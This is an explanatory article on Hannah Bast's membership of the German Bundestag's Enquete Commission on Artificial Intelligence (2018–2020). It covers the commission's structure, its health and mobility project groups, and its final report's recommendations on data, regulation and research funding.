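# Hannah Bast on the Bundestag's Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

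## The commission and Hannah Bast's appointment to it

Hannah Bast is a German computer scientist who works on algorithms, search engines and route planning. She is professor of algorithms and data structures at the University of Freiburg. From September 2018 to October 2020 she was one of 19 outside experts on the Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which also included 19 members of the Bundestag (the German federal parliament). The commission studied AI and made recommendations for lawmakers. It published its final report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020.

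Most of the commission's output was collective, so a sentence in the final report is poor evidence of what any one of its 38 members thought. Identifying Bast's part requires distinguishing between what she said or signed, what the smaller groups she sat in recommended, and what the whole commission adopted.

### What an Enquete commission is

The Bundestag created Enquete commissions in 1969 to prepare decisions on difficult and wide-ranging subjects together with experts from outside parliament. Section 56 of the Rules of Procedure governs them, and the Bundestag's *Enquete-Kommissionen* (2014), a chapter of its data handbook, reproduces the text. Parliament can set up a commission on any large and important subject, and must do so if a quarter of its members ask for one. The motion must state the commission's mandate. The commission must report early enough for the Bundestag to debate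 the result before the electoral term ends. If it cannot finish, it submits an interim report, which parliament uses to decide whether the work continues.

In the 1990s the Bundestag set up enquete commissions on subjects as varied as the protection of the atmosphere, the legacy of the East German dictatorship and "so-called sects and psychogroups". The atmosphere commission met 131 times between June 1991 and October 1994. The commission closest to AI in that decade covered the future of the media and Germany's path into the information society, and met 46 times between January 1996 and June 1998.

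An Enquete commission advises parliament, not the government. This distinction was easy to miss in 2018, when several German bodies were discussing AI at once. Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist and spokeswoman of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, explained it at a public panel the day after the AI commission's first meeting. The transcript appeared as Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich (2019), *Künstliche Intelligenz*. Kurz pointed out that the Digital Council came under the Chancellor and the Data Ethics Commission also belonged to the government, while only the Enquete commission worked for the Bundestag.

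The commission's members could make recommendations but not laws. In a parliamentary question, the Greens said that an Enquete commission can have an effect only if the government takes up its recommendations, examines them carefully and, where possible, acts on them soon. Anna Christmann, a Green member of parliament who also sat on the commission, was the first person named on the question. The government answered it in *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*.

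### The mandate and the timetable

On 7 and 8 May 2018, the executive boards of the governing coalition's parliamentary groups, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, agreed to set up a commission on AI. The CSU-Landesgruppe, the group of the Bavarian CSU's members of parliament, set out the boards' reasons in *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag* (2018). The boards called AI the greatest technological driver of digitalisation and an increasingly important economic factor. They also considered AI systems different in kind from earlier programs because they could learn, while earlier programs followed procedures that people had written out.

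The boards' title for the commission was "Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic Potential". By 28 June, when the Bundestag voted to set it up, "economic potential" had become "economic, social and ecological potential". The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), a press release from the SPD's parliamentary group, credits the decision to the CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP and Die Linke, but not to the Greens or the AfD, though both took seats on the commission.

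The commission's members were to recommend ways to use the opportunities of AI for society and limit its risks, according to Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018). The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018) lists legal, ethical, economic, social and ecological questions for the commission to address, with a report due after the summer of 2020.

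Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and one of the 19 experts, described the commission's task more loosely at the panel with Kurz. He said the members would learn about the subject together and agree on what they were talking about. They would also try to ease some of the fear, and look for opportunities and for "no-go areas", meaning things done in other countries that Germany would not want to copy.

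The commission first met on 27 September 2018. Wolfgang Schäuble, then President of the Bundestag, attended, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). Parliament's television channel broadcast the meeting, but little happened beyond 38 people introducing themselves. Burchardt said the work alternated between meetings of a small circle, with one spokesperson from each party, to set the rough direction and meetings of the full commission.

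Two matters were still open that day, and both affect how much anyone can now learn about a single expert.

One question was whether the public could watch the commission's meetings. The Greens pressed for every meeting to be open, while other parties were divided. Burchardt opposed opening them all. He argued that members might want to talk a subject through among themselves first, and that a scientist should be able to say something without his boss seeing it on television. He was content with closed sessions and an occasional public one. His case for frank discussion is reasonable, but each closed session also removes a record of who argued for what.

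The other was how to divide the work. The members had agreed that there would be working groups, but not whether to cut them by ministry, by technology or by field of application, and they planned to discuss it at a retreat on 14 and 15 October. They ended up with fields of application. Two members of the commission, the trade unionist Lothar Schröder and the SPD politician René Röspel, later gave the reason in a reader of extracts from the final report, Schröder and Röspel (2020): the mandate was so broad that the members chose to study particular areas of life in parallel. The six project groups covered:

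- business
- the state
- health
- work, education and research
- mobility
- media

The commission and its project groups held 94 meetings in total. The final report consists of a main report on questions that concern all fields, followed by one report from each project group.

The commission had no group on algorithms, Bast's specialty, though it might have had one if its groups had been organised by technology. Bast became a deputy member of the groups on health and mobility.

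### How the parliamentary groups chose the experts

Under § 56, the parliamentary groups name the members of an Enquete commission by agreement, and the President of the Bundestag appoints them. If the groups cannot agree, each names members in proportion to its strength. The rule also sets a recommended maximum of nine members, not counting those the groups send from their own ranks. The AI commission had 19 experts, more than twice that number.

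In practice, each parliamentary group picked its own experts. The SPD announced its four on 11 September 2018: Sami Haddadin, a robotics researcher at the Technical University of Munich; Schröder, from the national executive of the trade union ver.di; Lena-Sophie Müller of D21, a network for the digital society; and Jan Kuhlen, a lawyer from the digital policy association D64. The term "expert" thus included people who knew a profession, a workforce or a field of policy.

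The full distribution can be worked out from the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a list of who sat in which project group on 12 June 2020. Without the members of parliament, it looks like this:

| Parliamentary group | Experts in its column |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Susanne Dehmel, Wolfgang Ecker, Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer, Antonio Krüger, Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, Sebastian Wieczorek |
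| SPD | Sami Haddadin, Jan Kuhlen, Lena-Sophie Müller, Lothar Schröder |
| AfD | Boris Hollas, Knut Löschke |
| FDP | Aljoscha Burchardt, Andrea Martin |
| Die Linke | Florian Butollo, Katharina Zweig |
| Greens | Hannah Bast, Stefan Heumann |

The Greens almost certainly nominated Bast, although this is an inference from her place in their column of the list, and the group itself did not announce it. The columns match the nominations wherever another source allows a check. All four experts the SPD announced are in the SPD column, and Burchardt, who said that the FDP had proposed him, is in the FDP's.

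A nomination is a much less certain guide to a person's politics. Kurz, who had sat on an Enquete commission, asked Burchardt on stage which group he was there for. He answered that the FDP had proposed him, but he belonged to no party and was there as a scientist, answerable to himself. A few minutes earlier, he had said that he often agreed with the Greens on substance. Kurz added that experts on an Enquete commission are formally independent.

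Schröder understood the job differently and served openly as a representative of the unions. After the commission had finished, he marked 21 union demands red, yellow or green according to how far he thought it had met them. He and Röspel printed the result at the front of their reader. The formal procedure was the same for him as for the nominated expert who answered only to himself. Bast's place in the Greens' column is not evidence that she belonged to the party or agreed with it on any particular question.

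### Bast's professional background

Bast works on algorithms and data structures, a field older and broader than the current wave of AI. Algorithms are step-by-step procedures for solving a problem, and data structures are ways of arranging information so that a program can access it quickly. Search engines and route planners depend on both because they must search a very large body of data while the user waits.

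From 2000 to 2007 Bast led a group of researchers in Saarbrücken, at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, and she has held the Freiburg chair since 2009. In between, she spent a sabbatical at Google in Zürich, where she developed a method that greatly sped up the calculation of public transport directions, and Google Maps has used it since 2010, according to *Freiburg computer scientist advises German parliament*, the University of Freiburg's announcement of her appointment to the commission. She became dean of Freiburg's Faculty of Engineering four days after the commission's first meeting.

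The University of Freiburg counts Bast's field, algorithms and data structures, as part of AI. When it advertised two new professorships in AI, it included the field among the areas in which seven professors and their groups at the faculty were doing AI research. Its staff page, *Das AI Team in Freiburg*, lists Bast for algorithms and data structures alongside Frank Hutter for machine learning, Thomas Brox for computer vision and Bernhard Nebel for the foundations of AI.

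In May 2018 the coalition distinguished between programmed and learning systems. Route planning relies largely on procedures that people design and write down, so it belongs to the older, programmed kind. Bast came to the commission with experience of such systems, including a method that had gone from research into a product in everyday use.

### The aim Bast stated

In the university's announcement, Bast said she saw it as "one of my tasks" to provide facts on what AI can do now and in the foreseeable future, what it cannot do, and "what the risks really are".

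An expert's claims about AI are easiest to check when they concern the present. On the day of the first meeting, Röspel said that AI was already supporting doctors in their work. A member with Bast's stated aim could ask which systems he meant, what they did for which patients, and how often they were wrong. Other people can check the answers and tell whether an expert overstates or understates what AI can do.

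The foreseeable future is harder to describe, because doing so requires a forecast. Experts also partly choose how far ahead to look. The commission as a whole later chose a short horizon and concentrated on learning systems already in use or realistic within a few years, as the extracts in Schröder and Röspel show.

Talking about what the risks *really* are suggests that people have some of them wrong. Others on and around the commission had the same impression in 2018, though they did not all see the same mistake. Kurz found the public debate full of fear, fed by commercial uses of machine learning in the United States and, more recently, by even creepier examples from China. Burchardt saw the opposite error among politicians, who he said had slept through thirty years of digitalisation and now hoped AI would carry the country back to the top of the world. A sober account of what AI can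 and cannot do would have been useful against both.

But facts do not settle what parliament should do. Suppose a diagnostic program misses one tumour in fifty, and we know how often doctors miss them. Whether a hospital may use the program without a doctor checking each result depends on those rates, but also on who bears the consequences of a mistake, who is liable for it and what patients are entitled to expect. The commission's mandate was to make recommendations, so its members had to answer such questions too. Bast did not indicate in her statement how she would answer them.

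Other experts revealed more of their views. Zweig, a computer scientist at Kaiserslautern who studies how algorithms judge people, wanted Germany to secure its freedom to shape AI, both for innovation and attractive jobs and for social and humane decisions. Burchardt hoped for research into AI that was more transparent and needed less data, and for an education and research budget closer in size to the arms budget. Both were saying what ought to happen. Bast's stated aim was narrower but in one respect more demanding, because getting the facts wrong would be enough to fail at it. She called it one of several tasks but did not name the others in the announcement.

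## Bast's project groups on health and mobility

Bast was a deputy member for the Greens in two of the commission's six project groups, group 3 on AI and health and group 5 on AI and mobility. Anna Christmann of the Greens chaired the health group, and Daniela Kluckert of the FDP chaired the mobility group. The health group met from February to September 2019 and the mobility group from October 2019 to July 2020, so Bast belonged to one or the other for most of the commission's term.

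### Bast's status as a deputy

The Bundestag's list of 12 June 2020 marks Bast as a deputy in both groups. Neither that list nor the groups' own member lists define the term, so it is unclear whether a deputy could speak, draft text and vote at every meeting, or only stood in when the full member was away.

Bast was a deputy member of her project groups because the Greens had only one full seat in each group and gave it to a member of parliament. Each group had 13 full members: five from the CDU/CSU, three from the SPD, two from the AfD and one each from the FDP, Die Linke and the Greens. The three smallest parliamentary groups each added one deputy. The Greens filled their full seats the same way in all six project groups, which left deputy places for their two experts, Bast and Stefan Heumann. Die Linke did the same with its two experts, while the FDP gave its experts full seats.

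After Lothar Schröder left the mobility group in January 2020, only four of its 17 members and deputies were experts from outside parliament: Wolfgang Ecker, Sebastian Wieczorek, Knut Löschke and Bast. The health group had six, including Bast.

There is no known public record of anything Bast said, wrote or voted for in either group. According to a footnote in each, the groups' published summaries give only the majority's position, with special votes reserved for the final report, so a member could have opposed a recommendation without the summary showing it. According to the Bundestag's *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, many other experts attended project group meetings as guests, so a well-informed passage on route planning could have come from Bast, another member or a guest.

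Some members published their own accounts. Andreas Steier, a CDU member of the health group, wrote that people readily accepted AI support in health care, but that protecting their data was an enormously important condition.

### What the mobility group recommended

People in Germany covered about 3.2 billion kilometres a day in 2017, 4% more than in 2008, according to figures from the mobility chapter that Schröder and Röspel reprinted. The mobility group asked how AI could help make travel comfortable, affordable, accessible and less harmful to the climate. It held sessions on road, rail, air and sea traffic, on platforms that combine several means of transport, and on competition and city planning. Its preliminary results appeared in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), dated 7 September.

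By then the pandemic had made some of the group's forecasts out of date, especially those for airlines and carmakers. The members stood by their recommendations but accepted that later studies might change how urgent each one was.

Data sharing came up in almost every session, and the group called it one of the dominant themes of AI, if not the dominant one. A car-sharing company, for example, knows when and where people rent cars. Competitors, city planners and makers of travel apps would like to have this data, but the company has commercial reasons to keep it to itself, and privacy law limits what it may pass on. The group wanted regulation to settle such conflicts, but did not say in its summary which companies would have to release which data, or at what price.

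A platform with many users collects more data, which can help it improve its service and attract still more users. To counter this, the mobility group wanted competition law to guarantee a fair exchange of data, and it suggested European rules of conduct to stop monopolies among mobility platforms from becoming entrenched. It also proposed funding decentralised alternatives so that dominant companies would have to try harder. It considered a single European legal framework indispensable in the long run.

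The group was cautious about liability. If a driverless car injures someone, the owner, the manufacturer or the software supplier might have to pay. The members advised lawmakers to check first which existing rules cover such cases and to change the law only where it falls short. They also wanted as few after-the-fact court rulings as possible. These two aims can conflict, because courts often have to interpret old rules when they are applied to a new kind of accident.

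The group called for more test fields and "real-world laboratories", ideally networked across Europe, where developers can try out systems under everyday conditions. It expected tests to make the technology safer and more efficient, and to help the public accept it. It also wanted public transport trials in the countryside to become regular services, for instance on fixed routes between transport hubs.

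Some of the advice applied to one kind of transport only:

- **Road:** Industry, research institutes and public authorities should work together more closely. New funding rules for universities should make it easier for small companies and authorities to join projects.
- **Rail:** The government and parliament should use the state's position as main shareholder to make Deutsche Bahn adopt the AI that already exists as fast as possible, and set milestones for what comes later.
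- **Air:** Europe should press on with merging its national airspaces into one, because many of the gains from AI depend on it. Autonomous flight needs a broad public debate and high ethical standards.
- **Sea:** AI was still at a fairly early stage here, so the group mainly wanted more research, for example on supply chains that do less damage to the environment.

The demand on Deutsche Bahn is the most concrete of these because it names a company and a shareholder with the power to act. Most of the others give a direction without specifying how much should be done.

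### A journey by train, bus and shared car

The group's recommendations on platforms are the closest to Bast's field, route planning, though that does not show she wrote them. The group wanted to improve "intermodal" travel, or journeys combining several means of transport. It named the free availability and standardised exchange of data as a central concern.

An invented journey shows why. A traveller takes a train that arrives in a small town at 8:52, walks five minutes to the bus stop and catches the 9:00 bus. At 9:25 the bus reaches a village where a shared car is waiting. The traveller drives the last 12 minutes and arrives at 9:37.

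If the train is six minutes late, the traveller gets to the bus stop at 9:03 and the bus has gone. The next one leaves at 10:00, so the traveller would arrive at 10:37. But if a shared car is free beside the station, the drive from there takes 35 minutes. A planner that uses data on both the delay and the car can get the traveller there at 9:38, almost an hour earlier than one that uses only the timetables.

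To find that route, the planner needs data from at least three operators:

| Part of the journey | Data known in advance | Data that changes during the day |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Timetable, location of stations | Delays, cancellations, platform changes |
| Walk to the bus | Distance and walking time | Closed exits, broken lifts |
| Bus | Timetable, location of stops | Delays, diversions |
| Shared car | Prices, places where customers may leave the car | Which cars are free, fuel or battery level, traffic |

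The planner treats all this as one large network. Each point is a place at a certain time, and each link is a ride, a walk or a wait. An algorithm then searches the network for the quickest route, the cheapest, or the one with the fewest changes. The planner removes some links when a train is late and adds others when a car becomes available.

The search works only if the data are compatible. The railway may identify the station by a number, while the bus company uses a name and the car-sharing company uses map coordinates. Unless someone matches the three, the planner cannot plan a change there. Companies may also use "available" to mean different things, either that a car is free now or that nobody has booked it for the next hour.

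If every operator uses its own format, each platform has to write a separate converter for each operator. With 20 operators and five platforms, that makes 100 converters. With a common format, each operator and each platform needs only one, or 25 in all. This helps new companies most, because they would otherwise have to build 20 converters before they could compete. The group argued that open data and standardised exchange would make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

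A car-sharing company could adopt a common data format and still refuse to reveal where its cars are, so the group's recommendation needed to cover both availability and standardisation. Availability is politically harder, because companies lose an advantage when they give data away.

Very little in this example requires machine learning, though it could help with predictions, such as how late the train will be or whether the car will still be free in an hour. Those predictions also depend on the operators' data, so the group's recommendation is sound with or without AI.

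The group saw particular value for the countryside, where buses are few and a missed connection matters more. There, it wanted to encourage car sharing and ride pooling, in which passengers with similar routes share a vehicle, and to expand driverless public transport. It suggested tax incentives and clearer liability rules for car sharing between private individuals.

Parliament has since considered a bill to replace the 2013 law on intelligent transport systems. According to a Bundestag committee report, the bill would impose duties to provide data and is meant to make mobility services work together. Paul Schneider (2026), in *Potenziale der Digitalisierung nutzen*, a statement for the transport committee from the Wuppertal Institute, a climate and energy research body, called data on mobility services a key to innovation, mobility for all and progress towards climate neutrality. The bill's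 stated purpose is to adapt German law to changed European rules, so its overlap with the group's advice does not show that the advice led to it.

### Certifying AI systems and checking that they work

The mobility group also considered how to approve AI systems for use. It advised starting with the existing standards for systems without AI, to avoid slowing development unnecessarily. Further standards could follow if needed.

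There is a good case for this, because many safety requirements concern what a system does, regardless of how it was built. If an emergency brake must stop a car within a certain distance, inspectors can measure that distance whether engineers programmed the obstacle detector by hand or trained it on pictures.

Other requirements are harder to apply to neural networks. Inspectors may ask engineers to point to the part of a program that fulfils a given safety rule, but a network trained to recognise pedestrians has no line of code that defines a pedestrian. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and good results on one set of pictures do not guarantee good results on the next.

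The group recommended a research programme on the verification and validation of AI systems, a field it described as still almost untouched. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, for instance whether it detects the required share of pedestrians in a defined test. Validation means checking whether it does its job in real use, for instance on a rainy evening when many pedestrians are behind umbrellas. The group wanted to link the programme to basic research funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), but gave no budget or date for it in its summary.

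The two recommendations fit together somewhat uncomfortably. If researchers had barely begun to work out how to check AI systems, a certificate based on older standards might offer less assurance than it appeared to. That is tolerable for software that schedules train maintenance but much less so for a self-driving car. The group did not distinguish between such cases in its advice on certification, but the full commission, in its main report, wanted to limit special requirements to high-risk applications. The group's passages on data exchange, certification and the research programme went into the final report almost word for word, as the extracts in Schröder and Röspel show.

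### The health group

The health group started with specific uses of AI and worked out what the health system would need for them. According to the Bundestag's summary of the group's results, dated 18 December 2019, the group saw great potential in image recognition for detecting cancer early. It wanted clear liability, standards for acceptable error rates and a continuing role for doctors in diagnosis.

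Speech analysis software can pick up slight irregularities that people would miss, and so help diagnose Alzheimer's disease sooner. But doctors cannot cure Alzheimer's, and a patient diagnosed sooner may have to live with the knowledge for longer. The group asked doctors to be especially sensitive in such cases and later recommended a right not to know.

Some intensive care units already monitored blood values automatically to spot sepsis earlier. A project at the Robert Bosch Hospital in Stuttgart aimed to go further and warn of problems before a patient's health declined. Developing such methods also requires samples from healthy people for comparison, so the group asked how much medical data collection is desirable.

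The health group proposed letting patients volunteer their data for research, choose how much to release, and withdraw their consent later. Separate trust centres would remove the patients' names or replace them with codes, and a national register, or a network of registers, would make the data available to researchers. The group did not explain in the summary how withdrawal would work once a trust centre had made a record fully anonymous, or once a company had trained a system on it.

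All of this required better computers in hospitals. The group cited an estimate by the association of German university hospitals that each member hospital was underinvesting in IT by €5 million to €10 million a year. The group also wanted to train health workers to use AI and to fund long-term projects that bring research from the laboratory into treatment.

When it considered approval, the health group put more weight on what is special about AI than the mobility group later did. This difference may reflect the two fields more than any disagreement. Unlike a medicine, a learning system can change after approval. If it goes on learning, doctors may soon be using a version that nobody has tested, but if regulators freeze it, patients lose the improvements. The group asked the government to work in Europe for approval rules that allow systems to develop safely, and for clear requirements for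 certifying medical AI software.

The group also wanted patients to be able to refuse AI, but only if this did not cause disproportionate extra costs for the health system or put other patients at a disadvantage. A patient could probably insist that a doctor read an X-ray without software as long as doctors still did so routinely. If hospitals came to rely on the software and kept fewer radiologists, the same request would become more expensive and the patient's right to refuse would weaken.

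## The final report, its special votes and Bast's positions

The final report contains 71 special votes, in which members disagreed with the majority text or added to it, and six replies to those votes. The special votes are the best place to look for Bast's own positions, because members sign them individually. The Bundestag's executive summary lists the signatories of three special votes, and Bast is not among them. It is unconfirmed whether she signed any of the other 68.

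### How the commission put the report together

After the project groups finished, the full commission identified the subjects that had come up in several groups and covered them in the main report. These were data, discrimination, risk, law, ethics, society, ecological sustainability and research.

It also added a chapter on AI and Covid-19. Because of the pandemic, the members met by video or in hybrid sessions and dropped their planned focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland.

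Schröder and Röspel compiled their extracts because they thought the 800 pages were so full that readers could hardly keep track of them. Both men sat on the SPD side of the commission. They chose passages for trade unionists, partly according to Schröder's personal preferences, and did not alter the wording. The extracts are therefore reliable for what the commission wrote, but a poor guide to what it thought most important.

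The members presented their results in a live broadcast on 28 September 2020, a month before the report came out, and took questions from the public. According to the programme, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), Anna Christmann summed up for the Greens. The Bundestag minutes show that she also spoke when parliament debated the finished report, again for her parliamentary group and not for Bast.

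### What a signature shows

Signing a special vote is strong evidence of a member's opinion, because the member endorses a particular text about a particular chapter. But to dissent together, signatories may accept wording they would not have chosen.

A missing signature is much weaker evidence of agreement. A member who dislikes two of a chapter's ten recommendations could write her own dissent or join one that she only half agrees with. She might also sign nothing because she thinks the two aren't worth contesting, has no time, or feels that the chapter is too far from her field. Her name would then be missing, just as it would be if she had liked all ten.

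The three special votes in the Bundestag summary show how much signatures could vary within a group:

| Group | Text the signatories opposed | The group's experts who signed | The group's experts who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Summary chapter on data; main report's legal recommendations | Dehmel, Ecker, Filipović, Krüger, Müller-Lietzkow, Wieczorek | Klüwer |
| CDU/CSU | Summary chapter on people and society; recommendations on media markets | Dehmel, Ecker, Krüger, Wieczorek | Filipović, Klüwer, Müller-Lietzkow |
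| Die Linke | Summary chapter on business and work | Butollo | Zweig |

The same eight CDU/CSU members of parliament signed both of their group's votes, while the number of experts who signed fell from six to four. In each of the three cases, at least one of the group's experts did not sign. So even if the Greens filed a special vote in the final report, Bast may not have signed it.

The summary lists no dissent by the Greens from any of its own chapters, but those chapters are short selections, and the Greens may have objected to the longer texts behind them. The summary names individual members only as signatories, so it does not show who drafted what. Nothing in it connects Bast with the commission's positions on capabilities, data, regulation or research funding.

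### What AI can do

The commission chose not to define AI. Its members repeatedly criticised the term as awkward and emotionally charged, and thought it encouraged exaggerated hopes and fears. They instead described AI systems as systems that people design to solve complex problems by collecting and analysing data and then behaving appropriately.

The members then narrowed the subject to learning systems and used "AI system" in that sense in the rest of the report. According to the extracts in Schröder and Röspel, people provide only a starting configuration for such a system, which then adjusts how it works by training on data. The members added that the resulting behaviour is often hard for people to follow.

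Under that usage, much of Bast's own field drops out, including conventional route planners.

The members wrote that no AI system in 2020 came anywhere near human abilities. They noted that scientists disagreed about how near AI could ever come, and that such a development was considered very unlikely in the short or medium term. They therefore dealt only with "weak" AI, which is built for limited tasks.

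They wrote this description two years before ChatGPT, and it no longer fits the systems people use. It also shaped the whole report. Six groups could study six fields separately because a system for reading X-rays had little to do with one for sorting news. A general-purpose model that answers medical questions, writes articles and programs software would have belonged to several groups at once.

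The commission's warning about language has held up better. Words such as "learning" and "judging" are metaphors when applied to machines, and the members cautioned readers not to expect the same of a machine as of a person. They also held that only humans can bear responsibility, however much machines can do.

Bast had offered in 2018 to provide facts on this subject, but that does not show that she wrote the passage two years later.

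### Data

Like the mobility group, the commission worried that companies with a lot of data would become impossible to challenge. Smaller competitors could respond by pooling their data. But companies that share data risk breaking competition law, and the members found that this legal uncertainty often stopped companies from trying.

The commission saw a need to promote voluntary data sharing or to develop policies on rights of access. The difference matters to small companies. Small insurers can pool their claims records if the law lets them, but they can get a much larger rival's records only if it agrees or the law compels it. The commission left both options open, which allowed it to agree on the problem without settling how far the state should go.

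On privacy, the members wanted to keep the balance that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) strikes between protecting data and allowing innovation. They wanted codes of conduct and certification to clear up doubts about how the rules apply to AI. They also called for an evaluation of these voluntary commitments after five years, with lawmakers replacing them if necessary.

They also suggested examining whether to make it a crime to deliberately identify people from anonymised data. If a hospital removed the names from its records but published an entry for a 94-year-old woman with a rare disease in a village of 300 people, her neighbours would recognise her. A company could identify thousands of patients by comparing the records with address lists. German law did not punish such attempts in 2020. A ban would need an exception for researchers, who test whether anonymisation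 works by trying to identify people.

The CDU/CSU, the largest group in the commission, dissented from part of the majority text. Its special vote covered the summary's chapter on data and the main report's legal recommendations, which include the passages on the GDPR and on identifying people. The summary does not include the group's reasons.

The best evidence for the Greens is a Bundestag motion from November 2018, early in the commission's term. In it, they rejected a "blind race" with the United States or China and called for an independent European path that took account of social justice and fundamental rights. The commission later recommended open data laws as an alternative to both China's state-driven model and an American model influenced by large platforms. The two positions are close, but many people outside the Greens also wanted a European path, and the parliamentary group,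 not Bast, produced the motion.

### Regulation

The members began with existing law. A company that sells a product containing AI must follow product safety and liability rules, and an employer that uses AI must respect data protection and the rights of the works council. The commission considered the current liability system basically suitable and saw no urgent need for new rules specific to AI.

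The commission was stricter about public authorities. Under the German constitution, people can challenge official decisions in court, and judges cannot review a discretionary decision without knowing the main reasons for it. Neural networks did not provide these reasons, so the commission concluded that authorities could not use them to make discretionary decisions. A computer could decide on its own only where a statute expressly allowed it and prescribed a fixed result.

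When an office must pay a benefit to everyone who meets certain conditions, a program can check the conditions and approve the payment, provided the law permits automation. If the office may also waive a condition in cases of hardship, a person has to weigh the circumstances and be able to explain the result.

A program that only advises an official is a harder case. The official can formally reject the advice, but if officials nearly always follow it, the advice in effect determines the decision. The commission thought that the need for legislation depended on how officials respond to such advice in practice, and asked for research on this.

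The members could not agree on sorting AI systems into general risk classes in advance. The idea came from the government's Data Ethics Commission, which presented its report on 23 October 2019. The Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019) describes a five-level scale based on how much harm a system could do. The Data Ethics Commission wanted to ban systems on the fifth level completely or in part.

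The dispute was about whether to fix general risk classes in advance, not about whether to consider risk. The Enquete commission wanted to limit special requirements to high-risk applications and avoid putting all AI under suspicion. It also wanted supervisors who already knew a sector, such as medicine or transport, to do most of the oversight.

Each approach has advantages. The same image recognition software can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, and a medical regulator is better placed to judge the second use than a body applying a general list. But a bank, a hospital and a bakery may all buy the same hiring software, and if it unfairly rejects older applicants, it isn't obvious which of their usual supervisors, if any, should act. Companies also benefit from knowing which rules will apply to a product before they build it.

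The Greens' motion does not show which side they took. In it they called a consistent legal framework a precondition for using AI, not a brake, but they wrote the motion eleven months before the Data Ethics Commission proposed its five levels.

The EU chose to fix categories in advance. Its AI Act of 2024 prohibits some practices and imposes special duties on high-risk systems. The Act limits the heaviest duties to high-risk uses, as the Enquete commission had wanted, but this does not show that the commission influenced it.

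Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up or name the authorities that would enforce the act, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut, a German research institute. Germany's bill to implement the act was still in committee nearly eight months later. Jonas Botta of the German Research Institute for Public Administration wrote an opinion on the bill, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026), for a hearing on 23 March 2026.

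The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), dated 10 June, covers a motion in which the Greens praised the act as a pioneering legal framework and asked Germany to implement it faster. An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

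### Research funding

The commission judged German AI research outstanding in many areas but not very visible internationally. It said Germany had a lot of catching up to do at the very top, where pay and working conditions made it hard to attract researchers from abroad and keep those already in Germany. The members wanted Germany and its European partners to invest "far more resources", but the Bundestag summary does not give a sum.

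According to the Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), the project group on business considered €3 billion up to 2025 comparatively little. A minority of the group held that AI as such did not deserve support and that public money should go only to AI that serves the common good. The summary does not name the minority, but it cannot have included Bast, because the Bundestag's list does not show her as a member of the group.

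The minority's test is easier to apply to products than to basic research. A ministry can compare a program that saves electricity with one that places advertisements, but it cannot judge a faster search algorithm this way, because the algorithm may end up in both. The full commission recommended funding the two kinds of work differently. It wanted research aimed at social goals, including "moonshot" projects that the market would not fund by itself, and more basic research on algorithms, systems, hardware and software, with a permanent place in universities.

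That last recommendation would directly benefit Bast's field, but it would equally benefit the other computer scientists on the commission, so it is weak evidence of who proposed it.

The main report also gave energy use as a reason to fund better algorithms. It cited a magazine's estimate that training one very large neural network could cause more than 300 tonnes of CO2 emissions, about five times what a car causes over its lifetime. A self-driving car needed around 2,500 watts for computing, or 10 to 20% of the power used for driving. The commission recommended funding research into sustainable programming for AI and developing a model curriculum for universities.

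### Criticism of the report

In *Nicht besonders clever*, an article about AI in journalism for the weekly Jungle World, Hoffmann (2020) found the commission's answers unconvincing. She criticised the members for failing to agree on an institution to oversee AI, and the project groups for not producing concrete measures.

Röspel defended the report on the day it came out. In the SPD-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), he said the members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled for two years, and had wanted to make the discussion of AI more objective. Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom (2020), praised the report as a "mammoth work" that would remain useful as a reference.

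Their answer only partly meets the criticism. A good reference work can make a debate better informed, but parliament had also asked for recommendations it could act on. Hoffmann's complaint about oversight is fair if Germany needed a new institution, though the commission had said that the existing authorities in each sector should be the main supervisors of AI. Her claim about concrete measures goes too far, since the media group, for example, proposed a digital tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social networks. The CDU/CSU dissented from the summary chapter that contains this proposal, which suggests that such a measure would have been hard to get through parliament.

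Schröder's comparison of the report with 21 union demands still gives her some support. He marked 15 demands green for agreement, four yellow for partial agreement and two red. One of the green demands is that AI must create more jobs than it destroys, which a commission can endorse even if no one knows how to achieve it. The two red demands were state support for part-time training and protection for whistleblowers, and parliament could have written both into law.
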